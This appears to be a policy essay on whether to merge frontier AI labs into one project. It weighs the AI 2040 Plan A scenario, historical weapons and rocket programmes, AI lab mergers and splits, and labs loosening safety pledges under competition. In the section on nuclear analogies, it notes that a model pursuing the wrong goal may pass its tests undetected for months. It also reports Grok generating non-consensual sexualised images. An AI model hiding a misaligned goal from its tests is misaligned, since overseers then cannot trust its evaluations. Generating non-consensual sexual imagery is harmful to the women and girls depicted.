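In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a recommended scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Scott Alexander, who also worked on *AI 2027*, describes the plan's core in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) as a joint regulatory regime with licensed data centres that each country can inspect.

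Plan A keeps several companies. One of its defenders, replying to critics under *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), wrote that it creates conditions in which "more companies, across more countries, have frontier AI", and that "we really tried" to reduce the concentration of power. Luisa Rodriguez and Elizabeth Cox describe the same aim in their summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* (2026), the project still warns that companies at present will choose what the market wants over what is safer. Its remedy is a common rule, agreed with China, that gives all of them more time.

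Openness provides much of the benefit of pooling research in a merger. Companies have to make their research public, so a safety technique found in one lab is available to the rest. In an episode set in 2031, quoted in the same critical post, a Chinese company gets promising results on AI that learns on the job, and companies and non-profits around the world quickly notice and begin to argue about it. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* (2026) adds that secret loyalties become harder to insert when outsiders can see the work, and that researchers at competing companies are well placed to spot violations. A single project would have no competitors to spot them.

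The drawback is that dangerous ideas spread too. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader argues that researchers who communicate freely will probably find a way to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, which inspections of large data centres would not catch. He would rather keep discoveries inside the lab that made them, or close the labs altogether. A defender of the plan replies that restricting communication between researchers would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, and that the plan already tries to slow progress in algorithms. If the reader is right that a dangerous system will need so little hardware, secrecy matters more than having several labs watch each other, and a closed single project becomes more attractive.

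The two scenarios mostly differ over China. In *AI 2027*, America has no agreement with China and merges its labs to stay ahead. In Plan A, the two countries reach an agreement, so America doesn't need to put half the world's compute in one company. Neither scenario examines what would happen if there were no agreement and the American labs stayed separate under a strict domestic rule. According to a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's announcement, the alternatives that accompany Plan A also leave out a US government takeover of the AI companies. Plan A therefore argues for keeping several companies if the United States and China have already agreed to slow down, but says much less about what to do if they haven't.

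## Historical cases: weapons laboratories, rockets and defence contractors

Governments have sometimes merged the developers of a strategic technology and sometimes paid for a second, competing developer. Unlike scenarios, these decisions had real consequences. Historians know the outcomes but still disagree about how much the merger or the rivalry contributed to them.

### The Manhattan Project

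In early 1942 nobody knew how to make enough material for an atomic bomb. A bomb needed either uranium-235, which is less than 1% of natural uranium and very hard to separate from the rest, or plutonium, which is made in reactors. American scientists had three ways of separating uranium and two reactor designs, and prominent scientists backed the main methods. Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley wanted to separate uranium with giant magnets. Harold Urey of Columbia led work on gas centrifuges and on diffusion, which pushes uranium gas through a porous barrier. Arthur Compton's group in Chicago worked on reactors.

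That May the scientists overseeing the work considered choosing one method but decided to pursue all five. They feared that Germany was ahead, and dropping the fastest method by mistake could have delayed them by months. The Army then took charge under General Leslie Groves. By the end of the year the project had dropped the centrifuge, but it built full-scale plants for magnetic separation, diffusion and reactors at the same time.

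The extra methods proved useful in ways nobody had planned. No single plant could enrich enough uranium in time, so in 1945 engineers passed it through several plants in sequence. By then, designers at Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory, had found that their simplest bomb design would not work with plutonium and had to invent another. The uranium bomb was a fallback in case the new design failed.

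Groves's project therefore shows that a single management can back several approaches, roughly as Richard Nelson later recommended for early research. But one of the methods survived only because Groves didn't control everything. The first plant in the 1945 sequence used thermal diffusion, which the physicist Philip Abelson had developed for the Navy. The Army's project had looked at the method early on and passed it over. Abelson carried on with Navy money, and in 1944 Robert Oppenheimer, the head of Los Alamos, heard of his progress and persuaded Groves to build a plant.

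Leslie Groves did not have to merge rival companies to run the Manhattan Project. His scientists came from universities, and the firms that built and ran his plants had no atomic weapons business of their own. A Manhattan Project for AI would have to combine labs that have customers, investors and competing products, which would be a different and probably harder job.

The project also tests whether people slow down once their rival is gone, as a sole lab does in Gan's model. By the end of 1944, Allied investigators had good evidence that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left Los Alamos for that reason. The rest carried on at full speed and tested a bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered. The war with Japan still gave them a reason to hurry, so this isn't a clean test, but a government that merged the AI labs would probably have some other reason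 to hurry too.

### A second weapons laboratory

After World War II, Los Alamos, which belonged to the civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), was the only American laboratory that designed nuclear weapons. When the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, the physicist Edward Teller began to press for a hydrogen bomb, and later for a second laboratory. According to SNAC's *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory* (2020), an entry in an archive directory, he wanted the second laboratory to provide competition, broaden the country's expertise and handle the extra work that new discoveries would bring.

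The Atomic Energy Commission and the leaders of Los Alamos objected to a second weapons laboratory. They argued that good weapons physicists were scarce and that a new laboratory would have to take them from Los Alamos, which was already working on the hydrogen bomb. Supporters of merging the AI labs make much the same argument about alignment researchers.

The historian Barton Hacker's *Creating the Nuclear Weapons Laboratory at Livermore* (1993) calls the usual story, in which Teller and his friends in the Air Force beat a complacent AEC, partisan and incomplete. *The Second Weapons Lab* (2020), a post on the blog Physics and History, also scorns the idea that Teller won by giving the defence secretary one briefing in March 1952. In Hacker's account, the AEC gave way partly because Lawrence could set up a second laboratory cheaply. He already had a site at Livermore, California, where he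 was building a particle accelerator, and a group of young physicists who had impressed the AEC by taking measurements at a 1951 bomb test. Oppenheimer and Gordon Dean, the AEC's chairman, later testified that this group had helped change their minds.

Livermore opened in September 1952 with 123 people and a budget of $600,000, and at first it mostly helped Los Alamos with measurements. Its own first designs, tested in 1953 and 1954, exploded with far less force than expected. By then it had more than a thousand staff and a budget of $14 million, and Hacker found that the failures had little effect on its growth. A government may find it hard to stop funding a second laboratory that it started as an experiment.

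Los Alamos exploded the first full hydrogen bomb on 1 November 1952, two months after Livermore opened, using an idea that Teller and Stanislaw Ulam had worked out in March 1951. According to Washington Monthly, historians think the bad feeling between the two laboratories was probably worth it because competition gave America the hydrogen bomb sooner. The dates don't fit that view very well, because Livermore had hardly started, although the threat of a rival may have hurried Los Alamos along.

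Livermore's effect on later designs is easier to see. Its first director, Herbert York, meant it to be a "new ideas" laboratory, in the words of the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, and it took bigger technical risks than Los Alamos. Its best-known early success was the warhead for Polaris, the first American missile that submarines could fire from under water. Teller had promised the Navy a much lighter warhead than Los Alamos thought possible, and Livermore delivered it. But in the 1960s engineers discovered that a safety device in many of the Polaris warheads could jam, and that a large share of them might have failed to explode.

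The rivalry needed outside support. *Warhead politics*, Sybil Francis's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, attributes the two laboratories' different strategies to military demand, support in Congress for competition and an informal rule against duplicating each other's work. The government owned both laboratories and the University of California ran them under contract, so they are a poor model for companies that compete for customers. They are a better model for a government that takes over the AI labs and deliberately keeps two teams, each with its own director, though few people in the AI debate propose this.

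Such a government would keep one of the main benefits of separate labs, which is that each team can judge the other's work. This became more important after 1992, when the United States stopped nuclear test explosions and designers could no longer settle disagreements by testing. Each laboratory now reviews the other's warheads. Physicists at the other laboratory have the knowledge to find flaws in a secret weapon, which outsiders rarely have. They also have some incentive to find them, while the designers' own colleagues may be reluctant to look.

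Competition also produced more weapons. *Laid-Back in the Lab, Maybe, but They Spurred the Weapons Race* (Markoff, 2011) reports Francis's view that Livermore was meant to compete with Los Alamos and create new ideas. Whether Livermore is a success or a warning depends on whether one thinks the arms race was already too fast, and the same is true of competition between AI labs.

### The Soviet Moon programme

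The Soviet attempt to land a man on the Moon is the usual example of harmful rivalry. The state owned every design bureau, but the men who ran them were bitter competitors. Sergei Korolev, who had launched the first satellite and the first man into space, planned a giant rocket called the N1. Valentin Glushko, the country's leading rocket engine designer, disagreed with him about the fuel and refused to build the engines. Korolev turned to Nikolai Kuznetsov, whose bureau made aircraft engines. Kuznetsov's rocket engines were much smaller, so the first stage needed 30 of them.

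In 1964 the Soviet government gave the Moon landing to Korolev and a crewed flight around the Moon to a third designer, Vladimir Chelomei, who employed the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev's son. It therefore paid for two rockets and two spacecraft. Korolev's N1 flew four times between 1969 and 1972, and failed each time before its first stage had finished firing. The government stopped the programme in 1974. NASA, which had settled on one plan and one giant rocket in 1962, had landed two men on the Moon in July 1969.

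It is hard to say how much of this the rivalry explains, because any one of several other problems might have been enough to lose the race. Soviet leaders approved a landing three years after President Kennedy did, and they spent far less on it. To save time and money, the engineers never fired the complete first stage on the ground before flying it. Korolev died in January 1966.

The quarrel over engines is the best evidence for unity, because it deprived the N1 of help from the country's most experienced engine bureau. But Korolev and Glushko would still have disagreed about fuel inside a merged organisation, and somebody would still have had to overrule one of them. The Soviet government already had the power to do that and didn't use it. The lesson may be that a country with scarce resources needs someone willing to choose, and that a merger doesn't guarantee this.

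The comparison with AI is also limited because the Soviet Union could barely afford one Moon programme, whereas at least three American companies had frontier models at the end of 2026. The comparison would be closer if the next generation of models cost more than any one of these companies could raise.

Some of the duplicated work proved useful later. Chelomei's rocket, the Proton, carried satellites for decades, and Glushko's old bureau sold engines to the Americans for the Atlas V rocket.

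### United Launch Alliance

Lockheed Martin made the Atlas V rocket, and Boeing made its competitor, the Delta IV. By 2005 these were the only two companies that could launch the American government's larger satellites. Neither had enough work, because the commercial market they had built their rockets for had collapsed. That May they announced a joint venture, the United Launch Alliance (ULA), which would combine their rocket businesses and leave the government with a single supplier. This makes it the closest American precedent for merging all the frontier labs.

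The companies promised savings, but the Pentagon supported the merger because it expected fewer launch failures, as the Department of Defense (2006) argued in a letter to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the antitrust agency reviewing the deal. Launch records from 1973 to 2003 suggested that rockets fail less when crews launch them more often, and each company was launching too rarely to be safe. A single workforce would get more practice and could share its knowledge. When the Delta IV had battery trouble, Boeing solved it with Lockheed's batteries, but only after the two companies had spent more than two months sorting out the contract. An AI lab that needed a rival's safety technique might well face similar delays.

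The Pentagon insisted on keeping both rockets so that it would have a second design ready to fly if one failed. Rockets are grounded for seven months on average after a failure, and some had been grounded for almost two years. The merger that created ULA therefore combined the organisations but kept the designs separate, at least at first.

The Pentagon acknowledged that, on the most negative view, the merger would almost certainly harm competition, raise prices in the long run and reduce innovation. It also judged the promised savings too small to justify these harms on their own. Five years earlier it had opposed a merger that would have created a monopoly in nuclear shipbuilding, because it saw no comparable gain in national security.

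The antitrust officials were unconvinced. Michael Moiseyev (2006), who led the FTC staff's review, told the Pentagon that ULA would be a lasting monopoly, since a new competitor would need many years and more than $1 billion. He doubted that the government would receive much of the $150 million a year that the companies hoped to save. He also disputed that competition harmed reliability. Although the Pentagon had planned to divide its launches between the two companies, it could still have given more to whichever performed better, and Moiseyev thought this would have given both a reason to perform well.

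SpaceX, then a small company that had never reached orbit, also objected. It complained in *Comments of Space Exploration Technologies Corp* (2006) that the Air Force had already assigned its launches through 2011 to Boeing and Lockheed, and that subsidies would let ULA undercut newcomers elsewhere. It wanted the FTC to block the merger or at least end both advantages.

The FTC approved the merger by five votes to none. Its conditions protected other makers of satellites and rockets from unfair treatment but did not try to replace the competition between Boeing and Lockheed. In *Statement of Commissioner William E. Kovacic*, Kovacic (2007) denied that national security called for a different kind of test and said the question was still how a merger would affect price, quality and innovation. Years later, he explained in *Competition Policy Retrospective* that the commissioners had expected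 to lose in court if they opposed the Pentagon. Even if they had won, the Pentagon could have created a monopoly anyway by choosing one of the two companies as its only supplier.

By its own count, ULA had launched 140 times without a failure by July 2020. Supporters of a single AI project can fairly cite this safety record as evidence that monopolies need not be careless.

It is unclear whether the merger deserves the credit. Kovacic calls it an unanswerable question whether Boeing and Lockheed would have done as well separately. If each had been 99% reliable, they would have had about a one in four chance of the same unbroken run. The merger also didn't work the way the Pentagon had expected. Tory Bruno, ULA's chief executive, said in 2018 that the Atlas and Delta staffs "didn't really mix all that much", and they kept duplicate managers from top to bottom. If the two groups stayed apart,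 neither can have gained much practice or knowledge from the other. Kovacic now thinks the regulators should have been more sceptical that two such fierce rivals would combine well. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were merged, their staffs might not mix any better.

The predictions about price were more accurate. ULA was the programme's only supplier between 2006 and 2013. GAO (2014), the auditing office of the US Congress, found that the Pentagon might not have known enough about ULA's costs to negotiate a fair price. SpaceX then won its first Air Force contract with a bid of $83 million, about 40% less than ULA had been charging. ULA cut the price of the Atlas V by about a third, but the rocket's list price in 2018 was still $109 million, compared with $61 million for SpaceX's Falcon 9.

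The government contributed to SpaceX's success. The commissioners had asked the Pentagon and NASA to help newcomers, but got only spoken, non-binding assurances. NASA gave SpaceX a $1.6 billion contract in 2008 to carry cargo to the International Space Station, and in 2014 SpaceX challenged the Air Force over contracts it had given to ULA without competition. Kovacic concludes that approving the merger was a sound decision, though he admits that he isn't neutral and that the decision could also be read as the FTC simply giving in. His argument depends heavily on the arrival of SpaceX, which the FTC had thought unlikely to succeed.

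A single AI project could not rely on the same remedy. If the government merged the labs to end the domestic race, it would also have to block new competitors, including any AI equivalent of SpaceX.

Once SpaceX could serve as the second supplier, ULA began replacing its two rockets with a single new one, the Vulcan. In February 2026 the Space Force stopped using the Vulcan for national security missions because of a problem with its boosters. SatNews' *Space Force Reassigns Six National Security Launches to SpaceX Amid Vulcan Grounding* (2026) reported that the Space Force moved six launches to SpaceX in October. On 15 November a Vulcan carrying 40 of Amazon's satellites failed to reach orbit. It was the first mission ULA had ever lost, according to Aviation Week's *ULA’s Vulcan Rocket Is Grounded For Third Time*.

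The Space Force could move those launches because another company had a different rocket, but it still has few alternatives. In 2025 it gave $13.5 billion in contracts to three companies (Albon, 2025, *Space Force issues $13.5 billion in contracts to 3 launch firms*). One of them, Blue Origin, has not yet qualified to fly these missions, and its rocket exploded on the launch pad in May 2026. SpaceX plans to use the Falcon 9 less as it turns to a larger rocket. *ULA's Vulcan mishap underscores U.S. "launch crisis"* (Novelly, 2026) describes a shortage that each new failure makes worse. As the Pentagon argued in 2006, a merged company can provide a backup, but only while someone requires it to keep one.

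### The defence mergers

ULA came at the end of a longer series of mergers. In 1993 William Perry, the deputy defence secretary, invited the heads of the big defence companies to a dinner known in the industry as the Last Supper. He urged them to merge their companies because the budget after the Cold War could not support them all. The number of aerospace and defence prime contractors, which deal directly with the Pentagon on major weapons, fell from 51 to 5. By the time of a 2022 Pentagon review, three sources supplied 90% of American missiles, according to OODA Loop's *Department of Defense Acknowledges that Contractor Consolidation has Created a National Security Risk* (2022).

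The Pentagon had reversed its policy in 30 years. The official who encouraged the mergers had worried about paying for too many companies, while the review warned of depending on too few. The war in Ukraine added a worry about production. Thropp (2023) reported that Halimah Najieb-Locke, a Pentagon official, thought having fewer contractors made it harder for everyone to increase output.

*The Myths of the Last Supper* (2025) disputes the idea that the industry consolidated only because of the dinner, and argues that the story puts too much blame on particular decisions. If falling budgets caused both the mergers and the loss of factories, some of the missing capacity would have disappeared even if all 51 companies had survived.

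Carril and Duggan (2020), in *The impact of industry consolidation on government procurement*, tried to isolate the effect of the mergers. The Pentagon buys thousands of kinds of goods and services, and each big merger affected some of these markets much more than others. Competition fell sharply where both merging companies had been large sellers but hardly changed where only one had been present. Carril and Duggan compared how contracts changed in the more and less affected markets between 1985 and 2001.

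Carril and Duggan estimate that a merger between two companies that each have 10% of a market would raise the share of money that the Pentagon awards without competition, or after receiving only one bid, by 7 percentage points. It would also raise the share in cost-plus contracts by 5 points. Under a cost-plus contract, the government pays whatever the work costs and adds a fee, so the contractor has little reason to economise. As a check, Carril and Duggan looked for the same effects from a merger that regulators had blocked, and the results supported their findings.

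Carril and Duggan then looked for higher costs and found none. Spending fell slightly faster in the markets that the mergers affected most, and large weapons programmes run by merged companies did not become significantly more expensive than others. Carril and Duggan think the Pentagon's power as a buyer explains this. The Pentagon is often the only customer, and a company that overcharges it has to negotiate with it again later.

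That seems plausible, though ULA's prices suggest that a powerful buyer doesn't always get a good deal from a monopoly. Unlike the merger that created ULA, the mergers of the 1990s mostly left the Pentagon with another supplier. The result also offers little reassurance to ordinary customers of a merged AI lab, who would lack the Pentagon's bargaining power. A government that bought AI from a single project for its own use might be better protected.

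The study ends in 2001, so it can't settle the complaints of the 2020s about capacity. It also measures only the cost of weapons the Pentagon bought and doesn't cover those that a vanished competitor might have invented. The drop from 51 to 5 also makes the change look somewhat larger than it was. Between 1990 and 2000 the five largest contractors' share of the Pentagon's contract money rose from 21.7% to 31.3%, a big increase, but other companies still received more than two thirds of the money. The government also stopped the consolidation before it was complete, suing to block a merger of Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman mainly because it feared a loss of innovation.

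### The trouble with nuclear analogies

Of these precedents, the Manhattan Project has the most influence on how politicians talk about AI. Chris Wright, the US energy secretary, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. Rebecca Gibbons argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026) that such comparisons are misdirecting policy. One of her objections is that a nuclear weapon does damage when a government decides to use it, whereas an AI company releases a general-purpose system to the public, and some users may put it to malicious ends. Groves and the directors of Livermore had one customer and never released anything to the public, so their experience is no guide to access, prices or public misuse.

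Gibbons does find one useful parallel. An American president can order a nuclear attack without anyone else's consent, and she sees a similar danger in letting the head of a company decide alone whether to release a powerful model. A single project would not necessarily remove that danger, since its leader might also be able to decide alone.

Weapons and rocket builders could also recognise their failures more easily than AI researchers can. When Livermore's first bombs fizzled or an N1 fell back to Earth, the failure was obvious to everyone involved. But a model that has learned to pursue the wrong goal may pass its tests and work well for months. ULA's 140 successes are therefore good evidence that a monopoly can repeat a difficult task when failures are obvious, but much weaker evidence that a monopoly could solve alignment.

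The conclusion also depends on which cases are chosen. People remember the Manhattan Project because it succeeded and the N1 because it failed, and adding one more case can easily change the impression they leave. In the early 1980s the United States planned to launch nearly all of its government satellites on the Space Shuttle, but the Shuttle was grounded for 32 months after the Challenger disaster in January 1986. Someone who started from that case would want two projects, rather than the single one they would want if they had started from the N1.

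These cases can disprove sweeping claims, such as that a single management always backs a single method or that a monopoly is always careless. They are too few and too different to show how likely a merged AI project is to succeed. Many supporters of a merger mainly want it to slow AI development, but nobody in these cases merged or divided anything for that reason. Groves wanted a bomb sooner, Teller wanted better bombs, and the Pentagon wanted reliable rockets and a cheaper defence industry.

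## Observation: mergers and splits among AI labs so far

AI companies have merged and split a few times, and these cases are closer to the proposal than any bomb or rocket program. Both mergers that went ahead joined groups that already had the same owner. Two other proposed mergers needed the agreement of the leaders of separate organisations, and neither happened.

### Google Brain and DeepMind

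From 2014, Google owned two leading AI research groups. Google Brain was part of the company's research division. DeepMind, based in London, operated more independently and became known for AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players. In 2021, The Wall Street Journal reported that DeepMind's managers had spent years negotiating for more independence, partly because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI, and that Google had ended the talks.

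On 20 April 2023 Google merged both groups into one unit, Google DeepMind, under DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis. ChatGPT had come out less than five months earlier, and Alba and Love (2023), in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain*, described the merger as an attempt to keep from falling behind. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that a single team backed by the company's computing power would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI". Hassabis wrote in a note published by Google DeepMind that he wanted greater speed and simpler decision-making. Both men also promised to act safely and responsibly, but the benefit they expected from merging was speed. That fits Gan's equations, in which pooled chips make a lab faster unless it chooses to hold back, and Google was still trying to catch up with OpenAI.

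The merger ended some duplication. DeepMind had trained the language models Gopher and Chinchilla while other Google researchers trained LaMDA and PaLM. The new unit's first big project was Gemini, a single series of models that could handle images and sound as well as text. Google released the first Gemini models in December 2023, less than eight months after the merger. Soon after Gemini 3 appeared in November 2025, Altman reportedly declared a "code red" at OpenAI. By the end of 2026, Gemini 4 was one of the three strongest public models.

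Google DeepMind also became more secretive, though this shift began at Google before the merger. According to The Washington Post, Jeff Dean, who then led Google's AI research, told staff in February 2023 to keep new findings to themselves until Google had turned them into products. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was holding back some papers on generative AI for six months.

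Other changes also make the merger's effect hard to isolate. ChatGPT had alarmed Google's managers, who would have pushed for faster releases with or without the merger, and Google had opened its own chatbot, Bard, to the public a month earlier. Google also spent far more on chips in the following years. We can't observe how Google would have done had it kept its teams apart, and the other labs are poor substitutes for that comparison. Anthropic started with much less and reached the frontier without merging with anyone. Meta had plenty of chips and a single management, but fell behind. So a lab can catch up without a merger, and money and unified management don't guarantee that it will.

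The merger of Google Brain and DeepMind probably helped, given how much the two groups had overlapped. At a minimum, it shows that former rivals can build a frontier model together. But they had shared an owner for nine years, and that owner could settle their disputes.

### OpenAI's approach to Anthropic

Two leading independent labs came closest to merging over a weekend in November 2023. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on Friday 17 November. Reuters' *OpenAI's board approached Anthropic CEO about top job and merger* (2023) cited two people who said the board had asked Dario Amodei to replace Altman and perhaps merge Anthropic with OpenAI, and that he had declined both.

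Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI founder who was its chief scientist and a director at the time of the talks, testified about them in October 2025. The *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* describes a call that weekend with Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever said he was "very unhappy" about the idea and the other directors were "a lot more supportive", Helen Toner most of all. He did not know whether Toner or Anthropic had contacted the other first.

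Toner disputes part of this. Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI's Bombshell Deposition* quotes her public reply that she did not bring about the call and that Sutskever was wrong about the other directors' support. Her testimony, which a jury heard in May 2026 during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, was more guarded. Field and Lopatto (2026) report in The Verge that she called the merger "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options". The directors evidently discussed a merger with Anthropic, and at least one of them opposed it, but how much the others wanted it is unclear.

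It is also unclear why the talks failed. Sutskever remembered Anthropic being excited but raising "practical obstacles", and he didn't know what they were. Marketing AI Institute suggests they may have been agreements with investors. This is a guess, but a reasonable one, because Microsoft was OpenAI's main backer while Amazon and Google were funding Anthropic.

Even if the lawyers had found a way to merge the labs, OpenAI might have had few employees left. *Google-backed Anthropic's CEO declines OpenAI's offer for merger* (Robson, 2023) reported that almost all of OpenAI's 700 employees threatened to quit over Altman's removal. News of the merger talks made many of them angrier. Sutskever testified that he had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told the court that he had tried to hire Altman and Greg Brockman to keep them from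 starting another competitor, but Altman was back in charge of OpenAI within days.

The directors seem to have been looking mainly for someone to run the company, so the episode is weak evidence about whether labs would merge to end a race. It is better evidence of an obstacle to merging, which is that researchers can leave even if the board signs over the company's shares, contracts and model weights.

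A dispute over control had already ended an earlier merger plan. In 2017 Musk, then one of OpenAI's backers, wanted to make it part of Tesla, his car company. Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026) describe an email in which his associate Shivon Zilis complained that Brockman and Sutskever would not let Musk, or anyone else, control OpenAI. Lopatto (2026) reported that one witness at the trial, who had opposed the plan, said being absorbed into another company would "kill a dream". Musk left the board in 2018 and later founded xAI to compete with OpenAI.

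### SpaceX and xAI

On 2 February 2026 Musk merged two of his own companies when SpaceX took over xAI. According to AFP's *Musk merges xAI into SpaceX in bid to build space data centers* (2026), his stated aim was to build solar-powered data centres in orbit. He also had financial reasons. Patience (2026), in *SpaceX Acquires xAI*, estimated that xAI was spending about $1 billion a month more than it could cover. Asplund, in *Why SpaceX acquired xAI*, noted that the deal gave xAI's investors a way to sell their shares once SpaceX went public.

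SpaceX did not train frontier models, so its deal with xAI left the number of frontier labs unchanged. The case therefore can't show what happens when a race loses a competitor. It might show whether a lab takes more care once a richer parent company funds it, but there is little sign that xAI did.

xAI's record was already poor before the merger. In January 2026, the month before, its model Grok produced tens of thousands of sexualised images of women and girls without their consent, according to *xAI Blasts Off*. In July the merged company released Grok 4.5. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77* reports that The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argues the company may have broken California law by publishing no transparency report with the model. One missing report is weak evidence about safety, and nothing connects it to the merger. Even with SpaceX's money, xAI still had rival labs to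 catch. Grok 4.5 was some months behind the best models, and in the Oxford race model a team that knows it is weak takes fewer safety precautions.

### The founding of Anthropic

Amodei was OpenAI's vice president of research until he left in late 2020 with several colleagues. In 2021 they founded Anthropic and promised to put safety first. Willison (2023) quotes a New York Times report that, before leaving, the group asked OpenAI's board to push Altman out.

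Safety was not their only reason. A Wall Street Journal article carried by To Vima mentions disputes over power and credit. Sutskever's deposition refers to Amodei wanting to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired, conditions Sutskever thought unfair. These motives don't discredit the split, since a researcher can be both ambitious and right about safety, but they make it hard to count every departure as a protest about safety.

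The best evidence that the split made the race worse is the release of ChatGPT. OpenAI had considered a March 2023 launch for a chat assistant, alongside GPT-4. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs OpenAI long running feud shaping the future of AI*, which relies on unnamed people familiar with the events, Altman heard in mid-November 2022 that Anthropic was working on a chatbot and ordered staff to release one as quickly as possible. ChatGPT came out on 30 November, about four months earlier than that plan. Toner testified that she learned of the release from screenshots on Twitter, but said she was used to the board being poorly informed.

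Anthropic had trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, early in 2022 and, by its account, held it back to do safety research. OpenAI seems to have heard about the chatbot but not that Anthropic was holding it back. Fudenberg and Koh warn about roughly this situation, in which a lab gains nothing from holding back because its rival can't see it doing so.

Since then, each company has repeatedly changed course because of the other. Amodei moved researchers onto reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, after seeing OpenAI succeed with them in 2024. OpenAI put more people on its coding product after Anthropic pulled ahead with Claude Code in late 2025. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast can fairly blame the split for some of that speed, but it is much harder to say how much, because the same researchers would have made OpenAI stronger if they had stayed,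 and OpenAI would still have been competing with Google.

In Gan's illustrative numbers, three labs run a slightly higher risk than two racing labs, even if one of the three keeps to the slow pace of the common rule. Extreme restraint by a newcomer therefore doesn't quite make up for adding another lab. Anthropic has shown nothing like that restraint, since by late 2026 it had one of the strongest models in the world. The founders' case for starting it has to depend on benefits that Gan leaves out, such as safety methods that other labs adopt, or the effect on OpenAI of knowing that unhappy researchers can go elsewhere.

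### Leaving as a check on a lab

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that people can respond to an organisation's decline by leaving or by staying and complaining. A credible threat to leave makes managers take complaints more seriously, but if leaving is too easy, the people who would have complained most effectively are the first to go.

Both effects are plausible at AI labs. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on controlling superintelligence, resigned in May 2024 and said publicly that safety had taken second place to products. Within weeks he was leading similar work at Anthropic. He could criticise OpenAI and still work in his field, and Anthropic gained a researcher whom OpenAI presumably didn't want to lose. But OpenAI also lost one of its most senior advocates of caution, as it had when Amodei's group left.

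People with safety concerns about an AI lab can speak out without a job at a rival lab, but they risk less if they can get one. David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, quit in 2026 and argued in The Atlantic that AI labs should operate like nuclear plants (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). Former insiders also gave evidence to the New York City Council that October, and one of them warned that safety fixes might be "duct tape" (Gioino, 2026, *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control*). Later that month, after OpenAI had fired safety researchers, twenty House Democrats asked Altman to protect whistleblowers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*).

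In a single project, researchers who resigned would have to leave frontier work in America. If the project were secret, they might not be able to explain why they left. When Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project, he agreed to tell colleagues that he was worried about his wife in Poland, so that his real reasons would not influence them. Strong legal protection for whistleblowers could partly make up for the lack of a rival employer, though the project's managers would still control who worked on the most capable models.

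The threat to leave also gives power to whichever side the staff support, which may not be the cautious one. In November 2023, OpenAI's staff used it to bring back a chief executive whom the board had dismissed for a lack of candour. The threat worked partly because Microsoft was ready to hire them all. In a single merged project, staff would have had less power over the board, which might have been better or worse for safety depending on whether the board was right.

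Researchers' ability to leave for another lab is a check on managers. A second lab strengthens that check far more than a sixth, because a researcher needs only one good alternative, provided it has different views on safety and no agreement against hiring its competitor's staff. This is a reason not to merge all the labs into one, but hardly a reason to keep every existing lab.

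## Observation: safety practice among competing labs

A researcher worried about safety gains little by changing labs unless the new lab is more careful. The labs do differ, and people disagree about whether competition improves or damages their safety practice. Dario Amodei thinks it does both. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he blamed commercial incentives for a "race to the bottom", but said Anthropic had always tried to create a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety.

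There is some evidence for each, but all of it comes from labs with rivals, so nobody can say how much more careful OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind would be if they built frontier models without competition.

### Shortened testing

The best-known reports of rushed testing concern OpenAI. In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that the company had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into one week to meet a May launch date. OpenAI launched the model one day before Google's annual developer conference. The company said the work had been stressful but denied cutting corners.

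In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some testers had less than a week to check o3, OpenAI's next big model, and that people familiar with the process blamed competition. Testers had spent six months on GPT-4 before its release in 2023, and one said they had found some of its dangerous abilities only after two months. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests faster.

That may be partly true, but automated tests mostly check for problems that somebody has already thought of. These reports are decent evidence that OpenAI rushed, but weaker evidence that it rushed because of rivals, since organisations without competitors also set themselves deadlines. NASA had no American rival in human spaceflight in 1986, yet schedule pressure contributed to the loss of Challenger.

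### Promises that depend on rivals

The labs' own safety policies are better evidence, because some of them cite competition as a reason to do less on safety. Most large labs now publish a safety framework. According to the Frontier Model Forum, these frameworks specify in advance which abilities would make a model too risky without enough safeguards, such as helping novices build biological weapons. They also explain how test results will affect decisions about development and release.

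In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework so that it could lower its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. Before doing so, it would have to confirm the release, announce the change, and judge that the change did not meaningfully add to the overall risk. Its safeguards would also have to remain more protective than the other developer's. Google DeepMind had said two months earlier that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. In February 2026 Anthropic went further and dropped its promise to stop training if it could not guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that such one-sided commitments made little sense while competitors pushed ahead.

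The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, "some citing competitor-contingent conditions".

Each lab's reasoning is defensible by itself, because withholding a model that helps people make weapons prevents little harm if a rival has already released a similar one. But when several labs reason this way, the least careful of them can loosen everyone's standards. OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than the offending lab means its own standards could still fall to just above that lab's.

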